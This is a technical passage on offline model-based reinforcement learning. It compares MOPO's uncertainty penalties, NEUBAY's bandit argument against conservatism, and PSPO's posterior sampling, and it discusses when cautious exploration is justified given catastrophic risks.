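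With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical $\lambda$ is 99, so a one-step error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$. They also cannot compute a valid $u$, so they use the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. MOPO's $u$ contains no term for disagreement between models, although people often describe the method as penalising such disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to epistemic uncertainty for learning on real robots.

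The penalty helped in the original experiments. On 12 D4RL datasets with six seeds each, MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the same method without a penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12. It could also learn a task different from the one in its data. From recordings of a simulated ant running straight ahead, it learned to run at an angle and scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded trajectory and 14 for MBPO.

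The exception was a hopper dataset that mixes expert and middling behaviour, on which MOPO scored 23.7 and imitating the data scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the dataset.

A noise estimate is a reasonable substitute for disagreement. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several penalties with the model's true one-step errors. They ran one test on datasets from other policies and a second on policies that had learned to exploit the model. For the second test, they trained policies without a penalty, took the five whose returns the model overstated most, and replayed their model-generated steps in the real simulator. The table gives each penalty's rank correlation with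 the error.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, exploited | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation, noise and disagreement combined | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Predicted noise probably works because a network that fits a region badly includes its own errors in the noise it predicts. On the half-cheetah, all three penalties ranked errors less well on the trajectories that exploited the model, where penalties are most needed. Lu and colleagues also found that successful penalties can be small far from the data, so a low penalty does not mean that the agent is near the data.

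### The dispute over caution in offline learning

Most offline algorithms are cautious because the agent cannot collect more data to correct the model's mistakes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which introduced NEUBAY, uses a two-armed bandit to show how caution can reduce return. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. The other arm gives a reward with an unknown probability $p$. After training, the agent has 100 pulls.

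The members of an ensemble trained on this dataset made similar predictions for the familiar arm, and the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the unseen arm. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always pulls the familiar arm. An agent that applies the robust criterion does the same, since the unseen arm might never give a reward. A Bayesian agent with memory tries the unseen arm for a while and then commits to the arm that looks better.

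Suppose every $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and an exploring agent tries the unseen arm ten times, then keeps it only if it gives a reward at least six times. This agent earns 47 on average if $p = 0.3$ and 79 if $p = 0.8$, while the cautious agent earns 50 whatever $p$ is. Averaged over $p$, the exploring agent earns 60, compared with 62.5 for an agent that knew $p$ from the start.

In this example, the benefit of trying the unseen arm depends on learning after deployment. With a single pull left, trying it would gain nothing on average. In NEUBAY's experiments on walking and running robots, such learning seems to have mattered less. An agent without memory averaged 75.8 on the D4RL datasets, compared with 80.1 for the full method, and did slightly better than the full method on NeoRL. In the ant mazes, though, removing memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

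PSPO also avoids penalties for uncertainty. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* gives each learned model $T$ a weight

$$P_k(T) \propto P_0(T)\,\exp\left(-\beta F_k(T)\right)$$

where $P_0$ is a uniform prior over the ensemble and $F_k(T)$ is the average squared gap between the current value estimates and the result of one Bellman update under $T$. The algorithm then improves the policy in small steps, and alternates between the two. Its theorems guarantee improvement for a sufficiently small step with the weights held fixed, under certain conditions. Reweighting the models afterwards can undo the gain.

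PSPO is still cautious in another way, although the paper calls it free of pessimism. It subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, so the best policy for given values $Q$ is proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, an action that $\mu$ takes once in a thousand times gets a probability of only 0.7%, even if its value is 2 higher than that of every other action. If $\mu$ never pulled the unseen arm, PSPO would never pull it either.

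The case for caution is strongest when a mistake could cause a large loss and the posterior is wrong. Suppose that in 2% of plausible environments the first pull of the unseen arm destroys the machine, a loss of 1,000. Trying the arm gains about 10 on average but carries an expected loss of 20, so a Bayesian with the right posterior would not pull it. But a set of five exact draws from that posterior would include no such environment 90% of the time, and a set of 100 would include none 13% of the time. Networks trained on data without accidents may all fail to predict the danger. In either case, the agent maximises an average that leaves out the loss of the machine.

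NEUBAY's results are consistent with this. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage, where a model must extrapolate most, and the hopper dataset on which a penalty nearly doubled its score was one of them. On average over D4RL's walking and running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference (80.4 against 80.1), while a large one lowered the score to 57.4. But a simulated robot can start again after it falls, so these averages are weak evidence about settings where a robot could not.

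Even a correct posterior does not settle whether to try the arm. If the danger were present in 0.5% of environments, the expected loss would be 5 and the mean rule would favour trying it. But if a company had a thousand such machines in the same environment and they all tried the arm at once, it would gain about 10 per machine if all went well and have a 1-in-200 chance of losing all of them.
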